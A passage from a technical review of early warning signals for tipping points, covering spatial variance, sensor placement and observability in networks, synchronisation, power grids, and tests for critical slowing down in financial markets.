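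So the signal survives in the total, although a score of 0.8 still leaves many errors when there is only one record. The total probably works because infections in one group cause infections in others, so the slow direction has the same sign in every group. Brett and colleagues also gave every newborn the same chance of vaccination, so immunity declined everywhere at once. In reality, unvaccinated people tend to cluster, and Brett and colleagues call for research on how this affects the warning. A single community near the threshold could be as hard to detect in national figures as the one failing unit in the table. A 2021 review, *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, notes disagreements between studies of similar epidemics.

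### Finding where a collapse begins

Even when an average gives a clear warning, it can't show where the loss of stability starts, and watching which parts collapse may not show this either. In another version of the vegetation model, two cells collapse together, but the second collapses only because it depends on the first for rain. Bathiany and colleagues found a clear rise in autocorrelation only in the first. They suggest using this difference to find the "hotspot", the group of cells that is actually losing stability.

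Their test case had 25 cells. Nine lost stability together, six depended on those nine, and the other ten dried out gradually or stayed green. The search looks for the group of cells whose combined record slows down most. For each candidate group, it applies Held and Kleinen's degenerate fingerprinting and measures how much the autocorrelation rises between simulations at several levels of background rainfall. There are over 33 million possible groups, so the search works like a tournament:

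1. Divide the cells at random into sets of up to five.
2. Score every combination of cells within each set.
3. Drop the cells that contribute least, divide the rest into new sets and repeat.

With four simulations of 1,000 years each, about half of the cells left at the end belonged to the hotspot, compared with 36 percent by chance. With 10,000 years each, 80 percent did. When the noise acted through rainfall, an adapted version of the search did better, with 76 and 96 percent. With this kind of noise, the hotspot cells fluctuated very little until late, so the first principal component of the whole region followed other cells and showed the slowing down only near the collapse.

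In the second part of the study, Bathiany and colleagues applied the search to a global climate model in which vegetation in North Africa and south-western Asia collapses about 5,500 and 3,500 years ago. They fitted a simpler model to the output and searched that, because in the original output plant cover was often stuck at 0 or 100 percent and the climate varied too much for the theory to hold. The search traced each collapse to a single grid cell.

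They then checked the result in the climate model itself. For the earlier collapse, the cell was near the northern Red Sea. Keeping this one cell bare eventually turned the whole region into desert, whereas keeping the north-eastern half of the region bare had no comparable effect on the rest. This experiment is much stronger evidence than a rising indicator alone. However, Bathiany and colleagues doubt that one cell has so much influence in reality, and they draw no conclusion about what caused the collapses in the full climate model, where random variability is large.

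### Comparing units at one moment

Spatial indicators combine many units without discarding the differences between them. Spatial variance is the variance across all units in a single snapshot, and spatial correlation measures how similar neighbouring units are at that moment. Both need many units but only one measurement of each, which helps when long records don't exist.

In the table's last row, where the opposing units leave the total unchanged, the spatial variance rises by 36 percent. If all 100 units instead rise and fall together, the differences between them stay the same, so the total shows the warning but the spatial variance does not. Neither measure helps much when a single unit is failing, because the variance estimated from one snapshot of 100 units has an error of about 14 percent.

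A bigger problem is that real units have permanently different resting states. If these have a variance of 4 and the variance of the units' fluctuations rises from 0.1 to 1, the spatial variance rises only from 4.1 to 5. *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) examines this problem in networks, where nodes with many neighbours tend to rest at different levels from nodes with few. In one of its models, weakening the links between nodes leads to a collapse but also makes the resting states more alike, so the spatial variance keeps falling until the tipping point.

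Their solution is to record each node's average state far from the tipping point and subtract this baseline before computing the variance. They tested it on 40 networks, 34 of them from real data, with four models and ten scenarios for approaching a transition. They counted an indicator as successful if it rose significantly more steeply from some point onwards. When the links weakened, the ordinary spatial variance succeeded in at most 20 percent of networks. With the baseline subtracted, it succeeded in at least 85 percent of networks in eight of the ten scenarios, and in 60 percent in the worst scenario. Subtracting the baseline did not make skewness, kurtosis or spatial correlation reliable.

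Bandara and colleagues found that about 20 percent of the nodes gave almost as good a warning as all of them, and how they chose the nodes hardly mattered. The error in an estimated variance shrinks with the square root of the number of units, so using a fifth of the nodes makes it only about 2.2 times as large. But a small sample works this well only if the change is spread across the network. If only five nodes in 100 are failing, a random sample of 20 will miss all five about a third of the time.

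The success rates are also weaker evidence of slowing down than they appear. Subtracting an old baseline removes the original differences between nodes but not those that develop later. If the nodes respond to the changing condition at different rates, their values drift apart, and the variance between them grows with the square of the change in the condition since the baseline. This variance would roughly quadruple over the second half of the approach even if recovery never slowed and there were no tipping point.

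Chen and colleagues saw this kind of false alarm in their grid without a tipping point. All ten scenarios of Bandara and colleagues end in a transition, so we can't tell from them how often the new indicator would raise a false alarm. In their comparison with ordinary variance, the new indicator outperformed the variance of a single node over time, even with 200 measurements at each step, but this result is less informative because a single node measured under fixed conditions doesn't have the same drift. Updating the baseline shortly before each snapshot would remove most of the drift but would require more measurements.

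### Averaging over time

Many records also average over time. If the averaging period is much longer than the recovery time, disturbances begin and end within one data point. Suppose a system's recovery time lengthens from one day to five:

| Period covered by each data point | Lag-1 autocorrelation before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| One week | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 30 days | 0.02 | 0.10 |

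With a year of monthly averages, the estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.3, so the rise in the last row would be too small to detect. The variance of the monthly averages still rises, about 22-fold in this example, because slower fluctuations cancel less within a month. But stronger noise would also raise the variance, and without a usable autocorrelation an analyst can't tell whether slower fluctuations or stronger noise caused the increase.

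The longest usable averaging period depends on the system. In the simplest epidemic model, with people infectious for five days, recovery from a disturbance takes 5/(1 − R) days, which is 25 days at R = 0.8 and 100 days at R = 0.95. The four-week counts that Brett and colleagues used are therefore short enough near the threshold. Brett, O'Dea and colleagues (2018), in *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data*, had already found that most early warning signals can predict the emergence of a disease from periodic case reports, even when the reports contain errors.

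## Where should a large network be monitored?

A grid operator or a conservation agency can decide where to put a limited number of sensors, whereas someone who relies on national case counts has little choice about what to measure. Control engineers have long studied the related problem of working out the state of a whole system from a few measurements. Their theory gives an exact condition under which a set of sensors will miss the slow direction entirely. It is less useful for choosing among sensors that all pick up some of the signal, so early warning researchers have developed their own rules.

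### Observability

A system is observable from a set of sensors if someone who knows its equations can work out every variable from the readings over time. In a noiseless linear system dx/dt = Jx, the readings are Cx, where each row of the matrix C holds the weights of one sensor. The first derivative of the readings is CJx, the second is CJ²x, and so on. Each derivative supplies more equations for the unknown state x.

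For n variables, Kalman's rank test stacks the matrices C, CJ, CJ², up to CJⁿ⁻¹. The readings determine the full state if and only if the stack has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. In the earlier example with x and y, a sensor on x gives the rows (1, 0) and (−0.55, 0.45), which are independent, so x alone is enough. A sensor on x − y gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is a multiple of the first, so this sensor can't determine the full state.

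Another version of the test checks one direction at a time. If the system starts at v, a point along the slow direction, it stays on that line and the readings are exp(λt)Cv. Each entry of Cv is one sensor's loading, so the sensors cannot detect the slow direction exactly when all their loadings are zero.

An early warning can come from one quantity of interest, without the full state. That quantity is functionally observable if the readings determine it, which they do if its weights are a combination of the rows in Kalman's stack. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) presents ways to find the fewest sensors for such a target. If the target is s = w·x, the size of the slow fluctuation, the condition reduces to the loading test, provided no other direction has the same eigenvalue. In theory, then, one sensor with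 a nonzero loading is enough for a system of any size.

### Reading sensors off the wiring

Both tests require the Jacobian, which is rarely known for a large network. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2013), in *Observability of complex systems*, use only the information about which variables appear in which equations. They divide the network into groups whose members all influence one another, directly or through other members. Every group that influences nothing outside itself needs at least one sensor, because measurements elsewhere are unaffected by it. In the biochemical reaction systems they studied, these sensors were also sufficient. In the example of the upper lake that drains into a lower one, the sensor belongs in the lower lake.

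Aparicio, Velasco and colleagues applied similar reasoning to early warning in *Identifying sensor species to predict critical transitions in complex ecosystems*. They proved that the structure of an ecological network is generally enough to identify a smallest set of "sensor species" from which one can determine the state of the whole ecosystem, whatever equations describe the populations. They tested the method in simulations and on data from a lake food web that went through a critical transition.

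Results of this kind hold for almost all parameter values, but they can fail at a tipping point. In the juvenile–adult–predator model of Boerlijst and colleagues, the adults' loading shrinks to zero as the system approaches the tipping point, like the loading of the ball's velocity in the flattening bowl. This happens even though every population influences the others, which suggests that monitoring any one of them would be enough.

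Noise causes trouble even without such exceptions. Suppose that five lakes drain into one another in a chain, each at a rate of 1, and that the only sensor is in the last lake. The system is observable, but working out the level of the first lake requires the fourth derivative of the readings. Estimating this by simple differences between readings 0.1 time units apart magnifies independent errors in the readings about 84,000-fold. A good filter would do much better, but it couldn't restore the details that four lakes have smoothed away. Observability is a yes-or-no property, so a system can be observable even when the loading is too small compared with the noise to give an early warning.

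A decoder trained on past data can sometimes replace the equations. In *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes*, Masuda, Eldo and Bandara (2026) used one to estimate the resting state of every node in a network from a few monitored nodes, called sentinels. For an epidemic model on a network of 62 dolphins, four sentinels gave an error of 0.43 percent of the range of values. The method works because the resting states in most of their models vary in only a few independent ways as conditions change. Randomly chosen sentinels sometimes gave very large errors. However, these decoders estimate resting levels, which may look normal while recovery from disturbances is slowing.

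### Nodes that are about to tip

In many networks, some nodes tip before others, and a sentinel that was useful before the first stage may be useless before the second. MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2022), in *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, studied this with a model in which every node has a low and a high resting state:

dxᵢ/dt = −(xᵢ − 1)(xᵢ − 4)(xᵢ − 7) + D Rᵢ + noise

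Here Rᵢ is the sum of the states of node i's neighbours and D is the coupling strength. They started with every node in the low state and raised D in small steps until at least 90 percent of the nodes had tipped. At each step they measured each node 250 times and computed five indicators, based on variances and autocorrelations, for several sets of nodes. One set, called High Input, contained the five untipped nodes with the largest Rᵢ.

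Those nodes should be good sentinels because their large input puts them closest to their own tipping points. If the input to a node is held fixed, its low state disappears when D Rᵢ reaches 10.4. A node with ten neighbours, all at a level of 1, reaches this threshold at a coupling D of about 1.04. If five of the neighbours have already tipped to a level of 7, it reaches the threshold at a coupling of only 0.26.

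Ten of the 23 networks showed clear stages. On these ten, the average standard deviation had a predicted Kendall's tau of 0.873 for the five High Input nodes, 0.883 for all the nodes still in the low state, and about 0.8 for the whole network. The gain over using every node was modest, but five nodes are much easier to monitor than a hundred. On the two networks that MacLaren and colleagues examined most closely, five random nodes showed no upward trend. The researchers updated the node sets at every step, so part of the random set's failure may come from comparing different nodes at different steps.

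Different nodes make the best sentinels when the system tips from the high state to the low state. MacLaren and colleagues also started with every node in the high state, added a constant stress of −15 and lowered D. Under these conditions a node tips when its input falls below 4.6, so the nodes with the smallest input tip first. The Low Input nodes gave good warnings in these runs, while the High Input nodes were useless.

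This explains an apparent disagreement with Aparicio and colleagues, whose method favours species with few partners. Their model starts with every species abundant and ends in collapse, so the species with few partners are the ones in danger. According to MacLaren and colleagues, when species collapsed in stages, Aparicio and colleagues' method correctly predicted the final collapse but tended to miss early losses.

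An operator who doesn't know how the nodes are connected can choose those with the largest standard deviation. In the runs that started from the low state, this worked about as well as High Input, because a node with a large input also receives more of its neighbours' fluctuations. It did much worse when MacLaren and colleagues chose the nodes from only ten measurements. Choosing nodes by their correlations with others was less reliable, with taus of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in the dolphin network but below 0.5 in an artificial network with a few highly connected nodes.

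### Choosing a set instead of the top of a ranking

All nodes in that model receive equally strong noise. In a network where noise differs between nodes, the node with the largest standard deviation may just be the one that receives the most noise. Five good sentinels may also be a poor set if they fluctuate together, since each then provides the same information as the others.

Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren (2024), in *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes*, address both problems. Their signal is the variance averaged over a set of nodes, and their method has four steps:

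1. Measure the covariance matrix of all the nodes under two different conditions, the second reasonably close to the tipping point.
2. For each candidate set, calculate the average variance μ under each condition and the sampling error of that average.
3. Choose the set with the largest d = |μ₁ − μ₂|/√(e₁² + e₂²), where e₁ and e₂ are the two sampling errors.
4. From then on, monitor only that set.

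For n nodes and L independent measurements, the squared sampling error is

e² = 2/(n²(L − 1)) × the sum of the squares of all entries in the set's covariance matrix

For a single node, e is the same fraction of the variance whatever the node, about 14 percent with 100 measurements. A noisier node has a proportionally larger error, so its larger variance is no advantage. Averaging the variances of several nodes helps if the nodes are not too closely correlated. If five nodes start with the same variance and show the same relative rise, using all five multiplies d by 2.2 when they are independent, by 1.6 when their correlations are 0.5, and by only 1.1 when their correlations are 0.9.

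Masuda and colleagues illustrate the effect of unequal noise with a chain of three nodes, of which the middle one tips first. The noise on the middle node has a strength of 0.1 throughout, and the last three columns give d:

| Noise on each outer node | Middle node alone | Two outer nodes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.72 | 4.97 | 6.77 |
| 0.7 | 5.49 | 4.93 | 5.10 |
| 0.015 | 4.69 | 6.08 | 4.84 |

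With equal noise, using every node is best. In the other two rows, the best choice leaves out the noisy nodes and also has the smallest variance.

They then tested the method on six larger networks with four kinds of dynamics. They tried every node and every pair, but only 5,000 random sets each of three, four and five nodes. In one run on a network of 50 nodes with equal noise, the node with the largest d gave the third-best warning of any single node, and the pair with the largest d ranked eighth of 1,225 pairs. Averaging all 50 nodes gave a better warning than any tested set of up to five.

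When noise and stress differed between nodes, the method usually beat both High or Low Input and choosing the nodes with the largest standard deviations. When noise was equal, choosing the nodes with the largest standard deviations was sometimes slightly better, by at most 0.078 in tau. The method's advantage over random sets of nodes shrank as the sets grew, and the method did poorly for a model of gene regulation on some networks.

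The main difficulty in practice is the second measurement, because an operator seldom knows whether conditions are already close to a tipping point. Another problem is using the same data to choose a node and to test it. Suppose that 50 independent nodes are perfectly stable and each has 100 measurements under each condition. The variance of the node with the largest d would typically appear to have risen by about 65 percent, or fallen by a similar factor, through chance alone. The warning should therefore come from data collected after the node is chosen.

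### Oscillators that fall into step

Some networks tip from disorder into synchrony, as when pedestrians on a bridge begin to sway together. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated the Kuramoto model, in which each node is a rotating oscillator with its own natural speed and pulls its neighbours towards its own phase. Above a certain coupling strength, many of the oscillators begin to rotate together. Kato and Masuda monitored only three to five sentinel nodes in each of nine networks, which ranged from 43 to 217 nodes.

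They compared three signals. The first, alignment, measures how closely the sentinels' phases agree on average. The second is the variance of this alignment over time. The third, which they introduced, is the variance of each oscillator's phase around its own steady rotation. They counted a transition as detected if, for three successive values of the coupling before the threshold, a curve that goes to infinity fitted the signal much better than a straight line.

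| Choice of nodes | What it requires | Detected from alignment | Detected from phase variance | Tau of phase variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | Sensors everywhere | 100% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Best ranked at 90% of the threshold | One full survey near the transition | 90% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Best ranked at 50% of the threshold | One full survey far from it | 56% | 88% | 0.62 |
| Most links | Wiring | 76% | 91% | 0.68 |
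| Fewest links | Wiring | 9% | 35% | 0.34 |
| Random | Nothing | 38% | 82% | 0.63 |

(The surveys rank nodes by how steadily they keep in step with the whole network when the signal is alignment, and by their own phase variance when that is the signal.)

A survey near the transition gives the best sentinels but is the hardest to obtain. When the survey was taken at half the threshold, sentinels chosen by phase variance had a slightly lower detection rate than the most connected nodes, which can be chosen without a survey. Doubling the number of randomly chosen sentinels raised their detection rate from 82 to 94 percent, so a few extra sensors can make up for not knowing where to put them.

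The choice of signal mattered even more. The variance of the alignment detected every transition when all nodes were observed, but at most 5 percent of them when only the small sets were, probably because a few unrelated oscillators often line up by chance. Four unrelated oscillators typically have an alignment of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1 for a hundred, so the alignment of a small set fluctuates strongly long before the transition.

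The detection rates are high partly because Kato and Masuda set the threshold at the point where the alignment of the whole network is 20 percent of the way to full synchrony. A detection based on alignment may therefore pick up the start of the transition itself. They also acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms, because every simulation headed towards synchrony.

### Random observers for a network that is breaking up

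Random placement of monitors is better justified when the danger is that the network itself will break into disconnected pieces. If nodes fail one after another, most of the surviving nodes at first stay linked in one giant component. When the share of surviving nodes falls to a critical value, p_c, this component disappears and only small clusters remain.

*Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) proposes making a random fraction of the nodes into observers, each of which records which nodes it can reach. The warning signal is the susceptibility, the number of nodes newly reached per observer added. A new observer in the giant component adds no nodes, because other observers already reach them, but one in a small cluster may add the whole cluster. The susceptibility therefore measures the size of the clusters that have broken away, which grow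 as the giant component comes close to disappearing.

For a random network in which every node has three links, p_c is 0.5 and the susceptibility near it is approximately

3/(4√(h + 4(p − p_c)²))

where p is the share of nodes that survive. With one node in a thousand as an observer, this gives 3.7 at p = 0.6, 7.2 at p = 0.55 and 24 at p_c. The signal also rises before some abrupt break-ups, in which the failure of one node brings down another that depends on it and the giant component vanishes in a jump.

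This signal doesn't depend on slowing down or require a time series, but the observers must be able to trace their connections through the network. There should also be many observers, and choosing well-connected nodes would defeat the purpose because most of them belong to the giant component. The formulas are for random networks with few short loops, so real networks may behave differently.

### Voltages and currents in a power grid

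In a power grid, an engineer has to choose what to measure as well as where. When a generator feeds a large grid through one line, with the voltage held constant at both ends, the power it delivers depends on the angle δ by which its rotation leads the grid's. The power reaches its maximum at 90 degrees, and beyond this point there is no steady state. As δ approaches 90 degrees, the restoring force on the angle falls in proportion to cos δ, and the variance of the angle grows as 1/cos δ.

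No sensor in this example measures the angle itself. The voltage halfway along the line is proportional to cos(δ/2), and the current is proportional to sin(δ/2). As δ rises from 10 to 80 degrees, these variances change as follows under constant noise:

| Measurement | Change in variance |
|---|---|
| Angle | 5.7-fold rise |
| Voltage halfway along the line | about 310-fold rise |
| Current | 3.4-fold rise |
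| Voltage at either end | No change |

The midpoint voltage hardly responds to the angle when the line is lightly loaded, but it responds more strongly as the load grows. Most of the rise in the voltage's variance comes from this stronger response, so the variance is a sensitive indicator of stress but a poor measure of recovery. At light loads, the response is so weak that measurement errors can hide the voltage's autocorrelation, while the current still follows the angle closely.

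*Identifying Useful Statistical Indicators of Proximity to Instability in Stochastic Power Systems* (Ghanavati, Hines and Lakoba, 2016) reports a similar division in more detailed grid models. Rising variance was a useful indicator in voltages, and rising autocorrelation was useful in the currents of certain lines. An operator who computed both from the nearest sensor could therefore miss one of them.

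### What an operator has to know beforehand

The rules differ most in the information they require:

| Rule | Knowledge required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loading test | The Jacobian near the tipping point | Rarely known for a large network |
| One sensor in each group that influences nothing outside itself | Wiring | Ignores how strong the signal is |
| Highest or lowest input | Wiring, the state of the nodes and the direction of tipping | Useless if the direction is wrong; weaker under unequal noise |
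| Largest standard deviation | A record of every node | Picks noisy nodes |
| Largest d | Records of every node at two times, one fairly near the transition | Such records are rare |
| Random nodes | Nothing | Can miss a local failure |

The wiring is often the easiest of these to obtain, especially in an engineered network, but it does not by itself show which nodes to monitor. The most connected nodes were good ones to monitor for synchrony and for tipping upwards, but they are among the last to tip in a collapse. An operator who has only a wiring diagram must therefore decide in advance which kind of failure to watch for.

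An operator without a wiring diagram needs to measure every node for at least one period. The method of Ghadami and colleagues can then estimate the loadings from fluctuations recorded some way from the transition, if the slowest direction at that time is the one that later fails. If a full survey is impossible, random sentinels are a reasonable choice for a change that involves the whole network, and extra sensors probably help more than a clever rule for placing them. Random placement offers little protection against a failure that begins in a few nodes, because a small sample can easily miss them all.

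## What have measures of co-movement shown in financial markets?

Researchers studying financial markets don't have to choose where to put sensors, because every listed company has a new price every day. They have used these prices to measure how closely banks, insurers and whole industries move together. Their measures use the same covariances and regressions as the methods in earlier sections, but were not designed to measure recovery.

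### The absorption ratio

Kritzman, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Principal Components as a Measure of Systemic Risk*, proposed the absorption ratio as a possible early warning signal of market stress. It is the share of the total variance of a set of returns that belongs to a fixed number of principal components, usually about a fifth as many as there are assets. (A return is the relative change in a price from one period to the next.)

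Suppose that 50 assets have equal variance and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The first component then carries (1 + 49ρ)/50 of the variance, and each of the others carries (1 − ρ)/50:

| Correlation between assets | Share of the first component | Share of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 22% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 61% | 68% |

Kritzman and colleagues find sudden increases in the ratio with a standardised shift, which is its average over the past 15 days minus its average over the past year, divided by its standard deviation over that year. They report that most of the largest falls in US share prices came after a spike in the ratio.

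That result is less impressive without a count of the spikes that were not followed by a fall. If a spike means a shift of more than one standard deviation, a series that wanders at random will show one about a quarter of the time, because its latest values are often far from its yearly average.

Apps (2020), in *Application of the Absorption Ratio to Illustrate Financial Connectedness and Interlinkages*, found that the absorption ratio gave no early warning for ten European banks and insurers. One component explained 70 to 80 percent of the variance in their returns. For ten assets of equal variance, this corresponds to correlations of about 0.67 to 0.78, which have little room to rise further.

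A high ratio means the assets are tightly coupled, so a shock to one is likely to come with losses on many others. It doesn't mean recovery is slow, because unless recent days get extra weight, shuffling the days would leave the ratio unchanged but destroy all evidence of how shocks fade.

Chen and colleagues proved that, in systems close to a tipping point, slowing down can raise the first component's share of the variance. But the absorption ratio is calculated from returns, which are changes in price, and the variance of changes hardly responds to slower recovery. The ratio could therefore miss slowing down.

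### Links between institutions

Billio, Getmansky and colleagues (2011), in *Econometric Measures of Connectedness and Systemic Risk in the Finance and Insurance*, sectors, studied the monthly returns of hedge funds, banks, broker-dealers and insurers. They took the 25 largest of each and computed principal components over 36 months at a time. The first component's share varied between 24 and 43 percent. It peaked in August 1998, during the crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and rose again in 2008. The share of the first ten components was also highest in the last period:

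| Period | Share of the first ten components |
|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 67% |
| 1996–1998 | 77% |
| 1999–2001 | 72% |
| 2002–2004 | 73% |
| 2006–2008 | 83% |

These percentages seem to overstate the co-movement. With 100 institutions and only 36 returns for each, ten components would account for about half of the variance even if the returns were unrelated.

Principal components don't show which institution moves first, so Billio and colleagues also used Granger causality. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve a forecast of the second series that already uses the second series' own past. The *degree of Granger causality* is the fraction of all ordered pairs of institutions with a statistically significant improvement. A hundred institutions form 9,900 such pairs, so a 5 percent significance threshold would produce nearly 500 links by chance. Billio and colleagues therefore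 used simulations to decide when the fraction was unusually high.

They found that all four sectors had become more closely linked over the decade before the 2007–2009 crisis. Banks and insurers affected hedge funds and broker-dealers more than the reverse, and this asymmetry became highly significant before the crisis. They also reported that the measures had some predictive power in data not used to build them.

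Francis Diebold and Kamil Yilmaz developed another measure of connectedness, based on the vector autoregression described earlier, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + noise. In this model, shocks that arrive after a forecast is made cause its error. Their method divides the variance of each institution's forecast error according to where those shocks began.

For example, suppose that a bank, a broker and a fund each receive independent daily shocks of equal variance. Half of the bank's return today is added to the returns of the broker and the fund tomorrow, and half of the broker's return is added to the fund's. For forecasts at least three days ahead, the shares are:

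| Forecast error of | From the bank | From the broker | From the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Broker | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Fund | 20% | 16% | 64% |

Total connectedness is the average share that comes from other institutions, here 19 percent. If the whole return is passed on instead of half, it rises to 42 percent. In both cases, a shock has disappeared completely by the third day after it arrives, and every eigenvalue of A is zero. Conversely, two institutions that recover very slowly but have no effect on each other have a connectedness of zero. (In real data, shocks often hit several institutions on the same day, so the analyst also needs a rule for dividing them up.)

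All these measures can reveal fragility, meaning that a loss could spread by many routes. None of them measures how quickly the market recovers from a disturbance, so a high value is not evidence of critical slowing down.

### Correlation can rise when the links stay the same

Correlation can rise without the coupling becoming tighter. In the example with 50 assets, a correlation of 0.2 could arise because a shared market factor supplies 20 percent of each asset's variance and independent shocks supply the rest. If the factor's variance rises sixfold while each asset responds to it exactly as before, the factor's contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and the independent part stays at 0.8. The correlation becomes 1.2/2.0, or 0.6, and the first component's share jumps from 22 to 61 percent.

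Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon, the latter also a co-author of the absorption ratio paper, described this bias in 2002. If two markets have a correlation of ρ and the variance of the one where the shocks start is multiplied by 1 + δ, the correlation becomes

ρ √((1 + δ)/(1 + δρ²))

although the link between them has not changed. After correcting for this, Forbes and Rigobon found almost no increase in correlations between stock markets during the 1987 crash, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. The correction requires knowing where the shocks started and how much larger they became, which is often unclear when several markets fall together.

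Diebold and Yilmaz's measure has the same weakness. If the variance of the bank's shocks rises sixfold in the example above, total connectedness rises from 19 to 43 percent, about as much as when the links double in strength. But if all shocks grow in the same proportion, correlations and connectedness stay the same.

According to Billio and colleagues, correlations between sectors such as hedge funds and banks tend to become much higher only during and after a systemic shock, which is too late for an early warning. Partly for this reason, they chose measures that don't depend on periods of extreme losses.

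### Direct tests for slowing down

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues applied the usual early warning procedure to three US and two European stock indexes in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016). For the Dow Jones index, they examined the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They used a moving window of 500 days and measured the trend in each indicator over the 250 days before each crash.

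Variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but autocorrelation showed only weak trends or none. Fast fluctuations also grew about as much as slow ones, whereas critical slowing down should mainly amplify the slow ones. The other indexes gave similar results.

This pattern suggests that the noise strength σ grew while the recovery rate stayed the same. Guttal and colleagues show that stronger noise alone can cause a crash, using a model of the form

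dx/dt = 3x − x³ + noise

The model has two stable states and is far from a tipping point. In either state the recovery time is a sixth of a time unit, however strong the noise. The standard approximation for weak noise gives an average wait before the system jumps to the other state of about 100 million time units with σ = 0.5 and about 130 with σ = 1.

Rising variance is therefore a possible warning even without slowing down, but it gives false alarms. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which variance rose very steadily. Seven began within a year before a crash or a smaller crisis, two began more than three years before one, and seven had no crisis nearby. The warning was active for about 22 of the 115 years. All four major crashes occurred during one of these periods or just after it, which is probably not just luck. However, the warning for the 2008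 crash began that February, when share prices had already been falling for four months.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, made a similar test on four crises. They used two lengths of data and compared each trend with those in 1,000 artificial price series, which they made by resampling the daily returns. For autocorrelation, they obtained these values of Kendall's tau and these probabilities of getting at least as large a tau by chance:

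| Crisis and series | Tau, 200 days | Probability | Tau, 500 days | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.045 | −0.57 | 0.84 |
| 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.90 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008, S&P 500 | −0.64 | 0.87 | −0.56 | 0.83 |
| 2008, TED spread | 0.49 | 0.19 | −0.38 | 0.70 |
| 2008, VIX | −0.60 | 0.87 | −0.51 | 0.83 |

(The TED spread is the gap between the rate at which banks lend to one another for three months and the rate on US government bills. The VIX measures how volatile investors expect the S&P 500 to be.)

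Diks and colleagues conclude that there is evidence of slowing down before the 1987 crash, but their results for the later crises are mixed or insignificant. Even the evidence for 1987 is weak, because the trend reverses with the longer record. They also tested the standard deviation and mutual information, for a total of 36 tests. Two passed a 5 percent threshold, about as many as would be expected by chance. The second was for mutual information in the TED spread. Diks and colleagues traced that trend to a change in the shape of the distribution, and it disappeared when they corrected for the change.

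The two papers also differ on variance. Diks and colleagues found no trend in the standard deviation that was significant at the 5 percent level. They suggest that different crises, windows and statistical methods may explain the disagreement.

### Why a price may hide slow recovery

These tests show that share prices didn't consistently slow down before crashes. It's less clear whether they show anything about the financial system behind the prices.

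Suppose a share has fallen 10 percent below its normal level and everyone expects it to return with a recovery time of 50 days. It would gain about 0.2 percent a day at first, a very large return for little risk. Investors would buy at once and push the price up until the easy profit was gone. The conditions that caused the fall, such as banks' reluctance to lend, might still take 50 days to improve, but the price would no longer show this. The same argument applies to any market where traders, including AI agents, can act on a forecast.

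If price changes are unpredictable, the price is a random walk, and the autocorrelation of the detrended price depends only on the filter used to remove the trend. The filter that Diks and colleagues used averages over about ten days on each side and gives an autocorrelation of about 0.80, whatever the state of the market. With this filter, the variance of the detrended price is about 2.3 times the variance of daily returns. If returns become more volatile, the variance rises and the autocorrelation stays the same, which is the pattern that Guttal and colleagues found. Real prices don't fit this model perfectly, since Guttal and colleagues also found that the detrended variance rose before some crashes when the variance of returns did not.

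Slowing down could even cause that pattern. For example, an asset might pay out in 20 days an amount that depends on the state, on that day, of a system that recovers gradually from shocks. Its price today is a forecast of the payment. If the system's recovery time is 10 days, 14 percent of a shock today will remain when the payment is due, compared with 82 percent if the recovery time is 100 days. The same shock therefore moves the price six times as much when recovery is slow, but the price changes are still unpredictable. From the price alone, an analyst couldn't distinguish slower recovery from larger shocks.

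Guttal and colleagues go too far when they conclude that crashes are not critical transitions, because their results fit both their explanation of growing noise and a system that is slowing down behind an efficiently traded price. Diks and colleagues are more cautious, noting that economists usually model the fundamental value of an asset as a random walk, which doesn't fit the idea of a steady state losing stability. They add that investors learn and react to warnings, so a credible signal of a crisis might bring it forward.

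### Spreads, depth and funding rates

Some financial quantities are less exposed to this problem because traders can't easily profit from their return to normal. One is the bid–ask spread, the difference between the prices at which a trader can buy and sell. Another is depth, the amount that someone can trade without moving the price much. A third is the interest rate at which banks and traders borrow.

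An investor can buy a cheap share today and sell it after it recovers, but can't do the same with a wide bid-ask spread. Dealers earn more from a wide spread, which attracts competitors who eventually narrow it. But competing takes capital, which tends to be scarce during a crisis, so the recovery can be slow and still show in the data. Similarly, everyone may expect overnight borrowing to be cheaper next week, but no one can borrow at next week's rate today. Longer loans and derivatives already include such forecasts in their prices, so trading is more likely to hide a slow recovery there.

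There is little evidence yet that these quantities give better warnings. In tests by Diks and colleagues, the autocorrelation of the TED spread rose over the last 200 days before the 2008 crisis, while that of the S&P 500 fell. One would expect this difference if prices hide slow recovery, but the rise was not significant, and over 500 days the trend was negative. The TED spread also uses three-month rates, which partly reflect expectations. Guttal and colleagues discuss bid–ask spreads and interbank rates as measures of liquidity, but they didn't test them for slowing down. They caution that LIBOR, the main interbank rate at the time, relied on rates the banks themselves declared.

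Houses are expensive and slow to trade, so predictable price movements can last longer than in the stock market. Diks and colleagues cite a study that found critical slowing down in the US housing market before the 2008 crisis. Guttal and colleagues question whether such a result would hold up in a thorough check of other window lengths and filters.

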